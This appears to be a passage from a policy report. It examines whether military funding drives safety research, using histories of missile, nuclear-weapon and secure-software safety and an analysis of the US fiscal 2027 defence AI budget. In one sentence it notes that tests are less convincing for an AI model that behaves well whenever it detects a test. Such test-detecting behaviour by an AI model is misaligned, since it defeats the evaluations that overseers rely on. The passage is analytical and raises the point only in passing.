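The share of military budgets that safety needs depends on whether companies add their own money to both capabilities and safety research. Moretti and colleagues did not estimate this separately for safety. They estimated an average response across whole industries, where nearly all research aimed at better products. Companies might respond less to safety funding because they have few customers for the results. They might respond more if a military test let them prove to cautious customers that a product was safe.

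Researchers could use existing methods to measure how military funding affects AI safety. The Air Force keeps the scores of firms that narrowly missed its awards. If it ran a broad competition for AI safety research, economists could compare firms just above and below the award cutoff on their later safety spending, the number of safety researchers they employed and how often their systems failed in independent tests. The same comparison in a capabilities competition would show whether military funding for capabilities also affects safety.

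## Case histories of reliability and safety: missiles, nuclear weapons and secure software

Economists have not measured how military spending affects safety, but historians have documented several programmes meant to improve it. The American armed forces have paid for electronics that last longer, missiles that are less likely to explode by accident, nuclear weapons that are harder to set off and computers that are harder to break into. These cases can be compared by lag, meaning the years between a capability entering service and somebody requiring it to be dependable or safe, and by trigger, meaning what prompted that requirement, such as an accident, a cost or outside pressure.

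### Electronics that kept failing

In the Second World War, radio and radar relied on vacuum tubes, glass devices that amplify signals and burn out like light bulbs. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, 60 percent of the airborne equipment sent to the Far East arrived damaged, and half of the equipment and spares in storage became unserviceable before use. The electronics on bombers ran for no more than 20 hours without trouble.

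The armed forces noticed the problem quickly. Bennett (1960) traces their response from a joint Army and Navy committee on tubes, formed in June 1943, to the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), which the Pentagon created in August 1952. Better tubes were only part of the answer, since a study found nothing wrong with one in three of the tubes that military technicians had removed.

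AGREE's 1957 report changed what the military asked for. It defined reliability much as President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI does, but as a probability over a stated length of time. AGREE wanted contracts to state a minimum reliability, and manufacturers to test samples under heat, cold and vibration to show that they had reached it. The electronics company RCA (1969) took credit for the first of these demonstration tests. It also wrote that its methods of predicting reliability had become standard for the Defense Department and industry, though it was promoting its own record.

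Reliability is usually measured by the mean time between failures, which is the total hours of operation divided by the number of failures. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of running for t hours without one is e<sup>−t/m</sup>, where m is the mean time between failures. On a 10-hour bombing mission, a set with a mean of 20 hours has a 61 percent chance of working throughout. The later average, above 950 hours according to the handbook, raises that chance to 99 percent.

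An army can test whether its equipment averages at least 950 hours between failures. To show this with 90 percent confidence, a manufacturer has to run the equipment for about 2,190 hours in total without a failure, which twenty sets can do in less than five days. This method is impractical for rare disasters. Showing with the same confidence that a plane crash has less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear bomb would take about 2.3 million crashes without a detonation.

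Civilian manufacturers widely adopted reliability engineering, since breakdowns cost airlines and telephone companies money too. The military's commitment was less steady. In the 1990s the Pentagon cancelled many of its detailed standards to buy commercial products more cheaply. When important satellites began to fail about a decade later, reviewers named the loss of some of those standards as one of the causes.

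### Missiles that exploded in their silos

Before ballistic missiles, the Air Force made aircraft safer largely by investigating crashes and correcting the next design. Learning from accidents was too dangerous with a missile that carried a nuclear warhead and many tonnes of fuel. In December 1960, a crew in California was lowering a fuelled Titan missile into its silo when the elevator gave way near the bottom, and the explosion wrecked the silo. An Air Force safety handbook attributes the loss to the elevator's counterweights. The designers had planned for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it again if they did not fire. This omission is another example of the unsafe requirements Leveson describes.

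In 1962 the Air Force's missile division issued requirements for "system safety". Contractors had to look for hazards from the start of the design and consider the whole system, including its crew and procedures, as well as each part. Four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos over the next two years. The Air Force then extended the approach to other systems. In 1969 the Pentagon issued a standard for all the services, MIL-STD-882, and a revised version is still in force.

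The standard requires a contractor to rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and to remove it by design if possible. If not, the contractor turns to guards and automatic cut-offs, then warnings, then training. An official must sign off on any remaining risk, and larger risks need a more senior official. This makes someone answerable for the danger but does not forbid it, so a programme can comply and still field a hazardous weapon.

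The best-known technique from this period is fault-tree analysis. Ericson (1999) credits it to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories, who developed it for the Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Boeing later applied it to the whole missile system, and one Air Force contract required a fault tree to estimate the chance of an inadvertent launch. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), reviewers of the early design found that small power surges could in principle imitate the launch signal and launch all 50 missiles of a squadron, and the Air Force had to pay for a redesign.

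A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. Where any one of several causes is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate. Where all of them have to happen together, the analyst uses an AND gate. A simple tree for an accidental launch might have three basic events, with invented probabilities for one missile in one year:

- An electrical fault produces a false launch signal: 1 in 1,000.
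- A mistake during maintenance produces a false launch signal: 2 in 1,000.
- The safety switch that should block false signals is stuck open to them: 1 in 1,000.

An OR gate joins the electrical fault and the maintenance mistake, so the chance of a false signal is 1 − (0.999 × 0.998), or about 3 in 1,000. An AND gate joins that result to the stuck switch, so it is multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 chance that the switch is stuck, which gives 3 in a million per missile per year. At that rate, a force of 1,000 missiles would have about a 9 percent chance of at least one accidental launch in 30 years.

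The tree also shows where money would help most. Eliminating electrical faults would lower the risk by only a third, while adding a second switch, as good as the first and independent of it, would lower the risk to 3 in a billion. But that figure holds only if the switches really are independent. If a fire with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 could both produce a false signal and jam the two switches, and the analyst did not think to include it in the tree, the true risk would be more than 3,000 times the calculated one.

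Fault trees spread well beyond missiles. Boeing adapted them for aircraft design, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists nuclear power, chemical plants and pharmaceuticals among the later users. An international standard now covers the method. Within a few years of the first accidents, the military had therefore funded a safety technique with large civilian benefits.

### Nuclear weapons that must always and never explode

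A nuclear weapon has to explode whenever the president orders it and at no other time. Weapon designers call these requirements "always" and "never". "Always" is a requirement for reliability and "never" is one for safety, and they conflict, as in Leveson's example of the bomb. A bomb that needs five parts to work, each 99 percent reliable, will go off 95 percent of the time. Adding two equally reliable locks would lower that to 93 percent.

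In a typical design, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds a plutonium core. Setting off the shell at many points at once squeezes the core and starts the nuclear reaction. In an accident, a bullet or a fall is more likely to set off the shell at a single point. That explosion should scatter plutonium but not start a large nuclear reaction. Engineers call a weapon with this property one-point safe.

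In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them:

| Situation | Event to prevent | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the arming signal | Nuclear detonation caused by faulty components | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| A fire, crash or other abnormal event, before the arming signal | Nuclear detonation caused by faulty components | 1 in a million per accident |
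| The explosive goes off at any one point | Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

Accidents helped bring about these limits. In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the work on numerical limits from 1967, so the Thule accident was not the only trigger.

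By 1972, Sandia had a way to meet the limits for electrical faults. Engineers put the parts that fire the weapon inside a sealed region, which electricity could enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when an operator enters the right code, and the other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight. Each has less than one chance in 1,000 of closing by accident, so if they fail independently, the chance of both closing by accident is below one in a million. A third part, the weak link, guards against fire. It is a component the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, and heat destroys it before the strong links can fail.

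### From a known fix to a fitted one

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, but by the start of 1990 only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had it. In 1985 a presidential task group had complained that officials knew in 1973 of ways to make existing weapons safer but began modifying them only in 1984. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. They found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade.

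The panel blamed the delay on priorities. The programme for improving old weapons had put the production of new ones first, and officials kept unsafe weapons in service while they waited for replacements. Expense does not explain the delay well, since the panel considered the system "relatively simple and inexpensive". According to Stevens, delivery dates for new weapons at Sandia were absolute, and to his knowledge the laboratory never missed one. Safety modifications to old weapons apparently had no such deadlines.

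The SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried on bombers kept ready for take-off, was the most worrying example. From 1974, engineers warned that a fire or a collision on the runway could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Their warnings had circulated for 16 years by May 1990, when the Washington press and Congress took up the safety of several weapons. The next month the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missile off the alert bombers.

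In other weapons, greater safety clearly reduced capability. Insensitive high explosive usually will not detonate in a crash, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive. When the Navy was choosing the W88 warhead for its new Trident II missile in 1983, using the safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, shortening the missile's range by perhaps 10 percent, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. The Navy kept the conventional explosive, arguing that the safety gain was negligible because its missiles spent their time at sea or at isolated bases. It also did not choose a less dangerous rocket fuel for the third stage, which would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. Cheney still defended the warhead in May 1990, when the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted him as saying that it met all current safety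 standards.

The end of the Cold War solved many of these problems by making the weapons unnecessary. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, attributes much of the improvement after 1990 to the retirement of older weapon types. The fall in military demand thus brought about some of the safety improvements that years of recommendations had not.

Permissive action links (PALs) arrived faster. A PAL is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, so that a soldier or an ally cannot use it without authority. The United States began sending nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954. In late 1960 members of Congress toured the bases and found weapons on allied aircraft guarded by a single American soldier. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. American officials described the idea publicly that December, partly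 hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it.

Many officers disliked PALs because a lost code could prevent a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. In 1990, the Navy's missile submarines could still launch without a code from outside the submarine. In these cases, the armed forces accepted somewhat weaker protection against unauthorized use to make sure that weapons could always be launched when ordered.

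No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee panel commended the military for this record, but the political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. His *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documented a series of near-accidents and false warnings, many from the Cuban missile crisis, and argued that military organisations often protected their reputations rather than learning from such incidents. The record alone cannot settle the disagreement. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Even if each could have caused a nuclear explosion, the fact that none did would show only, with 90 percent confidence, that the chance per accident was below about 7 percent. Some of the weapons lacked their nuclear cores at the time, so the evidence is weaker than that calculation implies.

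### Computers for secret files

Early computers ran one job at a time, and an agency could protect its secrets by locking the room. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use a machine at once from separate terminals, so secret files could be in a computer's memory while someone without clearance was using it. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), the problem became urgent in 1967, when a defence contractor proposed selling time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project. The Pentagon discovered that it had no policy on the matter.

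A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reported in 1970 that existing technology could not make a shared computer safe for secrets. Two years later a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that the lack of secure shared computers cost it $100 million a year. Teams of testers had succeeded every time they tried to break into existing systems. The panel proposed spending $8 million on research. Its central idea was a small program that would check every request for data, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to analyse completely.

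The research lost its Air Force funding in 1976. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that some senior people in the service believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The Pentagon then stopped trying to build secure systems itself and offered to grade commercial ones. It published its criteria in 1983 in a volume that everyone called the Orange Book. Lipner's figures for completed evaluations show which grades companies actually sought:

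| Grade | Main addition at this grade | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, and clearing of old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
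| A1 | Mathematical proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

These totals include repeat evaluations of some products. The Pentagon had expected companies to start at C2 and climb. Instead, four-fifths of the evaluations were at B1 or below. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1, sold fewer than 30 copies. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 percent larger than for a B3, so Honeywell settled for B3.

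High grades were expensive partly because few people could do the work. In the early 1980s there were probably fewer than 200 verification specialists, and each could verify between two and six lines of code a day. At four lines a day, one person would have needed 12,500 working days, or about 50 years, to check the 50,000 statements in a security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation was developing. For this reason the Orange Book never required proof of the code itself, even at A1. Critics called that a travesty, because code can fail to match its specification even when the specification is sound.

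The delay hurt the sales prospects of Digital's kernel. The company conceived it in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow, customers were moving from shared machines to workstations, and the kernel could not connect to the common Ethernet network. Export controls threatened sales even to allies. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he judged the market too small. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products came late and cost more, so officials bought something cheaper and newer, and the small market then raised the price of secure products further. Requests for proposals often included strong security requirements that officials later waived.

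Acemoglu's market-size theory fits this history well. Banks wanted to stop people from altering data, and had little use for a system that kept secret files from officers with lower clearances. The military had to support the market for the top grades alone, and it did not buy enough. It did succeed in imposing C2 after a 1987 policy required that grade for national security systems. Individual logins and audit records are now common in civilian software, though Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. C2 was also a poor measure of security. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than unevaluated ones.

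### A helicopter that resisted hackers

The idea of proving code correct revived in the 2000s at NICTA, an Australian public research centre. Its researchers wrote seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. In 2009 they completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's code meets its specification. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the team found 160 bugs in the 8,700 lines of C code, 16 through testing and 144 while working on the proof.

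DARPA paid to put this technology into vehicles through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS. University researchers had shown in 2011 that they could take over an ordinary car through its wireless connections, and drones had similar weaknesses. No military disaster prompted the programme. The aircraft part of HACMS cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. Researchers tried their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself.

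In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, explains that she had professional attackers test the vehicles at the outset and after each of three 18-month phases to measure progress. The attackers had the source code and documents, and attended design meetings. At the start they easily took remote control of both aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) adds that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

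The engineers verified only some of the software on the helicopter's mission computer. They divided it into compartments and used seL4 to control the traffic between them. They rewrote the communications and mission code, and left the old camera software in a separate compartment. DARPA gave the attackers six weeks to break in, and they failed. It then gave them full control of the camera compartment, and they could not get out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack during a flight with people on board. Camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer, and some subsystems failed, but the helicopter stayed on course. The pilots noticed no difference in how it flew, which counts against the assumption in race models that safety always reduces performance.

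DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says that nobody has successfully hacked the system since, but the proof covers only the kernel and its configuration. The argument that the whole aircraft is secure remained informal, and the test did not include radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the programme's verified autopilot protects against malformed messages but leaves other kinds of attack possible.

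The approach could still be useful for AI. Verified software could isolate an AI model on a drone, as it did the untrusted camera software, and prevent it from reaching the flight controls or the radio directly. It could not prevent the model from mistaking an ally's vehicle for an enemy's and passing on the error through its permitted channel, because nobody has a complete specification of what a friendly vehicle looks like.

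Adoption has been slow, although DARPA has applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Congress told the Pentagon in a 2018 defence law to study them further. DARPA concedes that complexity had until recently kept verified software from wide use in the defence industry, and that engineers find the tools unpolished and hard to learn. NICTA released seL4 as open-source software in 2014, so civilian developers can use it without paying for the original proof. However, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the cost of new components of this quality as substantial.

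### Why some remedies came sooner

The dates in these histories only partly support the simple explanation that armed forces buy reliability early because breakdowns cause missions to fail, and buy safety later because accidents are rare.

| Case | Capability in service | Requirement or remedy | Lag | Main trigger | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable electronics | Wartime radio and radar, 1941 | AGREE report, 1957 | 16 years | Breakdowns in war | Wide |
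| Missile system safety | Atlas on alert, 1959 | Air Force requirements, 1962 | 3 years | Explosion in a silo | Wide |
| Locks on weapons in Europe | First weapons there, 1954 | Kennedy's order, 1962 | 8 years | Visit by members of Congress | None |
| Limits on nuclear accidents | First bombs, 1945 | Walske's letters, 1968 | 23 years | Crashes and staff studies | Methods only |
| Secure shared computers | Time-sharing at MIT, 1963 | Orange Book, 1983 | 20 years | Cost of separate machines | Lower grades |
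| Verified drone software | Predator drones over Bosnia, 1995 | Attack test in flight, 2017 | 22 years | Hacking demonstrations | Limited |

The lags depend on which events one counts. The lag for reliability would be two years if measured only to the tube committee of 1943, and the lag for Sandia's detonation safety system would be 18 years if measured from its invention to 1990, when about half of the weapons had it. Even so, missile safety is a clear exception to the simple explanation. It took three years, probably because an exploding missile destroyed the Air Force's own silo and endangered its own crew. For the Air Force, safety and reliability were nearly the same thing. The speed of the response seems to depend more on who suffers when something goes wrong, and how often, than on whether engineers call the problem reliability or safety.

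The PALs do not fit this pattern either. They made no mission more likely to succeed, and the officers who had to use them objected. The military installed them quickly because civilians with authority over it wanted them and could check whether a weapon had one. Similarly, the military acted on the SRAM-A only when Congress and the press became involved. Outside pressure is therefore a second route to safety, but it depends on outsiders finding out about the problem, and secrecy delayed that by 16 years for the SRAM-A.

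The computer cases show that a large financial loss is not enough to make buyers demand security. Anderson estimated that insecure computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year, but the loss was spread over many offices, and each official who bought a computer saw only the higher price of the secure one. HACMS paid people to cause the failure under controlled conditions, which made the danger visible without a disaster. AI developers and military testers can do the same with many kinds of misuse and malfunction, though the results are less convincing for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

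These six cases probably make military buyers look better than they were, because each produced a remedy that someone thought worth recording. Hazards that the armed forces never addressed are missing because they left no requirement or trigger that could be dated. Long lags would also matter more for AI than they did for bombs that stayed in service for decades. Digital's secure kernel was obsolete after about eight years of development, and developers replace AI models much faster.

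## Budget records: what military AI money buys

Military money makes safety research grow faster than capabilities only if safety gets a larger share of that money than it gets of existing AI spending. No government publishes either share. American budget documents do show how much the armed forces want for AI, what the money is for and what Congress has changed, so they at least limit what safety's share of the new money could be.

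### How to read a US defence budget

The president's budget is only a request. Each year Congress passes an authorization act, which approves programmes and sets policy, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. Officials then commit the money to contracts and pay the bills over several years. Headlines about a request can therefore include money that the government never spends.

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration requested $1.45 trillion for defence, 44 percent more than the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), $1.1 trillion of this is in the base budget, which Congress settles through annual appropriations. The administration wanted the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Congress had already provided about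 $152 billion that way in 2025. The department's comptroller said that reconciliation suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money. Reconciliation also gives outsiders less to check. The 2025 law lacked the usual statement linking each sum to a budget line.

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the base bill and has less control over reconciliation, dislikes this arrangement. It notes that officials had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after Congress approved it. When Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap bill, programmes in the base budget continue but those funded through reconciliation do not.

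Budgets also divide money by account, and the account names can mislead. The 2027 request has $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that just under $220 billion of the research money was in the base budget, so about $125 billion was one-off money. According to the line items in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), three-quarters of that $125 billion was for drones ($53.6 billion, including money to buy them) and for strengthening industrial supply chains ($40.6 billion, more than half of it for critical minerals such as rare earths). The department put its new AI computers under procurement and operations.

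Anyone who added up the research accounts would thus count mineral supplies as research and miss the computers. This also limits how well the statistical studies apply to 2027. Moretti and colleagues found that private research rises with government research money, but they did not study drone orders and rare earths. The records of past spending are not fully reliable either, since the department has just failed its ninth audit, as Newsroom America reported in *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

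### Attempts to count AI spending

Military spending on AI is hard to isolate because AI is rarely the whole of a programme. A new fighter may have software that recognises targets, but its budget line also covers the engine and wings. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried to solve this problem by reading programme descriptions. For *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, they searched the fiscal 2020 research budgets of the armed services and DARPA for words such as "swarm" and "neural network". They looked only at the earlier stages of research, before full development of a weapon.

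The search matched 789 of the 2,312 pieces of research in the budgets, or 34 percent, to autonomy and 287, or 12 percent, to AI. More than two-thirds of the AI money also went to autonomy, so adding the two totals would count a lot of money twice. Counting whole programmes overstated the spending because most contained other work, while counting only the individual pieces understated it because some projects did not break down their costs. Konaev and colleagues warned that managers may have added fashionable AI terms to descriptions of work that involved little AI. They advised treating the results as a sign of priorities more than as a financial estimate.

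The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 autonomy descriptions (2 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI descriptions (4 percent). These percentages are a poor measure of how much of the research concerned safety, since a project can study verification without using the word, or use it only in passing. But they suggest that dependability was seldom a stated aim of military AI research at the time.

For fiscal 2021, the Pentagon requested $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI. The main AI and autonomy section of the 2027 request is 41 times as large, although much of the difference comes from counting drones and computer hardware.

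The Department of War now publishes its own totals. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons. It separately lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones.

| What counts as AI spending | Requested for fiscal 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Research on new AI methods and capabilities | 2.2 |
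| All AI, plus command networks | 58.5 |
| The one-off request for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" | 102.5 |
| All AI, command networks and autonomous systems | 112.5 |
| The same, plus defences against drones | 133.1 |

The last two rows assume that no programme is counted in more than one of the department's totals. The largest of the five figures is 60 times the smallest, yet a newspaper could fairly call any of them the Pentagon's AI budget.

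### The $102.5 billion request

The one-off request for next-generation technology and autonomy has four parts.

| Part | Amount ($ billion) | Account | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Research | Drones, defences against them, logistics, staff and software |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | 46.0 | Procurement (33.7) and operations (12.3) | Government-owned data centres and other computing |
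| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | Research | Classified |
| Pace Setting Projects | 0.5 | Research | Lead projects under the January AI strategy |

Most of the drone money would not buy AI. The largest item, $16.9 billion, is for purchases of uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles, some of which may have little autonomy. Another $14.4 billion is for defending more than 250 sites against enemy drones, $13.5 billion is for storing and moving equipment, and $4.3 billion is for recruiting, training and supporting operators. The remaining $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let many machines work together. If this is the only drone spending counted as AI, the AI part of the $102.5 billion falls to about $53 billion, nearly all of it for computing.

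The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request is for up to $54.6 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) calculated the increase at more than 24,000 percent and reported that officials had disclosed little about the group's work. The request includes $1 billion in the base budget, and Breaking Defense (2026) described the reliance on reconciliation as a bet.

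DAWG replaced Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025. A Washington Times review cited by DroneXL (2026) concluded that Replicator had apparently fielded only hundreds by then, though the exact number is classified. The administration still asked for about 240 times as much money for DAWG, even though its predecessor seems to have missed its target and DAWG's own results are mostly secret. Officials may have good classified reasons for confidence, but suppliers who don't know those reasons would conclude that the department pays for scale and speed before anyone has shown that the systems work.

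The computing request would fund a large central facility for training models, regional centres near military commands, and small computers in containers that can travel with troops. The intelligence agencies would share the system. The Department of War wants it because its units have bought clusters of AI chips separately, which it considers inefficient. The request spreads the $46.0 billion over three budget lines, which has caused confusion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported only one of the lines. The Congressional Research Service lists another, of $29.5 billion, under the name "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal".

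### Looking for the testing money

None of the four parts has safety or assurance in its name, and only one part's description mentions testing AI. That part, $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, includes "parallel development and test activities", in which the software improves as operators try it on real machines. The department does not say how much of that money is for tests.

Its longer overview of the whole budget promises resources to evaluate AI tools in real time and to test autonomous systems "to expedite delivery", but gives no sum for this either. The Department of War expects the results to help it drop models that perform badly and share those that work. Such tests would measure capability and probably reliability. They might also reveal dangerous behaviour, though that is not their stated purpose.

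The department is more explicit about testing elsewhere in the same budget. Its plan for Golden Dome, a missile defence system for the United States, includes "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation of all system components". A new office for explosives and propellants would get $500 million, partly to modernise testing. The request also includes about $170 million for F-35 "flight science" aircraft, which carry instruments for test flights. These weapons belong to fields with long-established test ranges and procedures, which may be why their planners mentioned testing.

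The lack of a budget line doesn't prove that nobody will test the AI. Military programmes normally pay for trials out of their development money, and the department has a separate account, of a few hundred million dollars a year, for overseeing trials of major weapons. Much of the detail on drones is also classified. The available descriptions still allow a rough upper limit on spending for testing and safety research, using two unrealistic assumptions. If all the money for collaborative autonomy went to testing, and the classified deterrence programme consisted entirely of safety research, the two would make up 6.7 percent of the $102.5 billion.

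AI computing is harder to classify because the same chips can train a target recogniser, search it for hidden flaws or process payroll. If officials reserved 1 percent of the new computing for testing and safety experiments, that share would be worth $460 million, but no budget table would show it. The division between capabilities and safety will depend on how officials allocate computing time, which they will decide long after Congress has voted.

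### What Congress has done

Congress is now unlikely to approve most of this money. Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) that Senate appropriators already doubted in June that a second defence reconciliation bill would pass. After the November elections, McDougall wrote in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026) that such a bill was probably no longer an option, and that the likely next chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. The current chairman, the Republican Mike Rogers, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America. Rogers thought any smaller bill would have to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran, which would leave little for data centres.

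Senate appropriators saved some of the programmes by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-off requests into their base bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists the main beneficiaries.

| Moved into the Senate's base bill | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Missiles and other munitions under multiyear contracts | 40.6 |
| Golden Dome | 9.4 |
| F-35 fighters | 5.7 |
| DAWG | 3.0 |
| The task force for defence against drones | 2.0 |
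| Everything else | about 8 |

The senators gave DAWG less than a twentieth of the money they moved. Even if all of the last $8 billion went to AI computing, it would cover less than a fifth of that $46 billion request. The Senate bill therefore keeps between 3 and 13 percent of the $102.5 billion, depending on what the $8 billion pays for and whether defences against drones are counted.

The senators argued that programmes which need money every year should not depend on one-time bills. They applied this to munitions and missile defence too, so they were not objecting to AI as such. Lawrence reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) that the committee thought reliance on reconciliation threatened Golden Dome's success. But when the senators had to choose, they put missiles first. The wars of 2026 had used up munitions, and the factories that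 replace them need long-term orders.

The base budget also contains AI money. The department's $58.5 billion total for AI and command networks includes about $12.5 billion outside the computing request, and its total for autonomous systems includes about $15 billion outside the drone request. Most of this appears to be in the base budget, so military AI spending will be substantial whatever happens to reconciliation. Congress may still trim it. The Senate Appropriations Committee kept its total almost exactly at the president's request, so it had to take the $69 billion from other programmes. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) has nearly the same total, $1.072 trillion.

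DAWG would still grow quickly. By September three congressional committees had accepted the $1 billion for it in the base budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. With the Senate's extra $3 billion, which would go through the individual armed services, its programmes would have about 18 times as much as in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to limit DAWG's funds, and the defence secretary's travel money, until the department delivers overdue reports. This condition doesn't concern the safety of the drones, but it shows that Congress can attach conditions to AI money.

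### Compared with commercial AI

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Most of this is for data centres and their equipment, though Amazon's share also includes warehouses. The Pentagon's whole computing request equals about 6 percent of that sum, and the department planned to spend it over several years. Even spending the full amount would not give the Pentagon as much influence over AI chips as the government had over the first integrated circuits.

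Income from defence is also small for the leading AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies may have received much less. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so the full $200 million would be about 1 percent of that quarter's revenue. A company in that position has little financial reason to redesign its main product because the military wants it faster or safer.

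Companies that specialise in defence are different, and Acemoglu's theory predicts the strongest effect there. Palantir earned about half of its revenue from governments in 2025, and makers of military drones depend on them even more. Military demand could still affect general-purpose models through competition for chips. If Congress had funded a $33.7 billion order for computing equipment, the order would have added to demand that chipmakers were already struggling to meet.

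### China, Britain and Europe

Less is known about other countries. CSET researchers estimated in 2019 that China's public spending on AI research, civilian and military together, was "on the order of a few billion dollars" in 2018. They had low to moderate confidence in the figure, as The Next Web's *Why China's ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) noted. The article argued that all AI is military AI because armies can use civilian advances. That is a fair caution about comparing budgets, but it is too broad for the question of what armies pay for. In 2021 another CSET report, *Harnessed Lightning*, used Chinese procurement notices to estimate that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Both estimates are too old to describe 2026, and neither shows how much of the spending went to safety.

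Britain's 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which will use AI to connect sensors with weapons. The government also planned to spend over £4 billion on drones and other autonomous systems during the current parliament. Its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and funds safety research, has received about £66 million a year. The institute belongs to the civilian science ministry, so its budget does not reflect military demand, though its work may help the armed forces.

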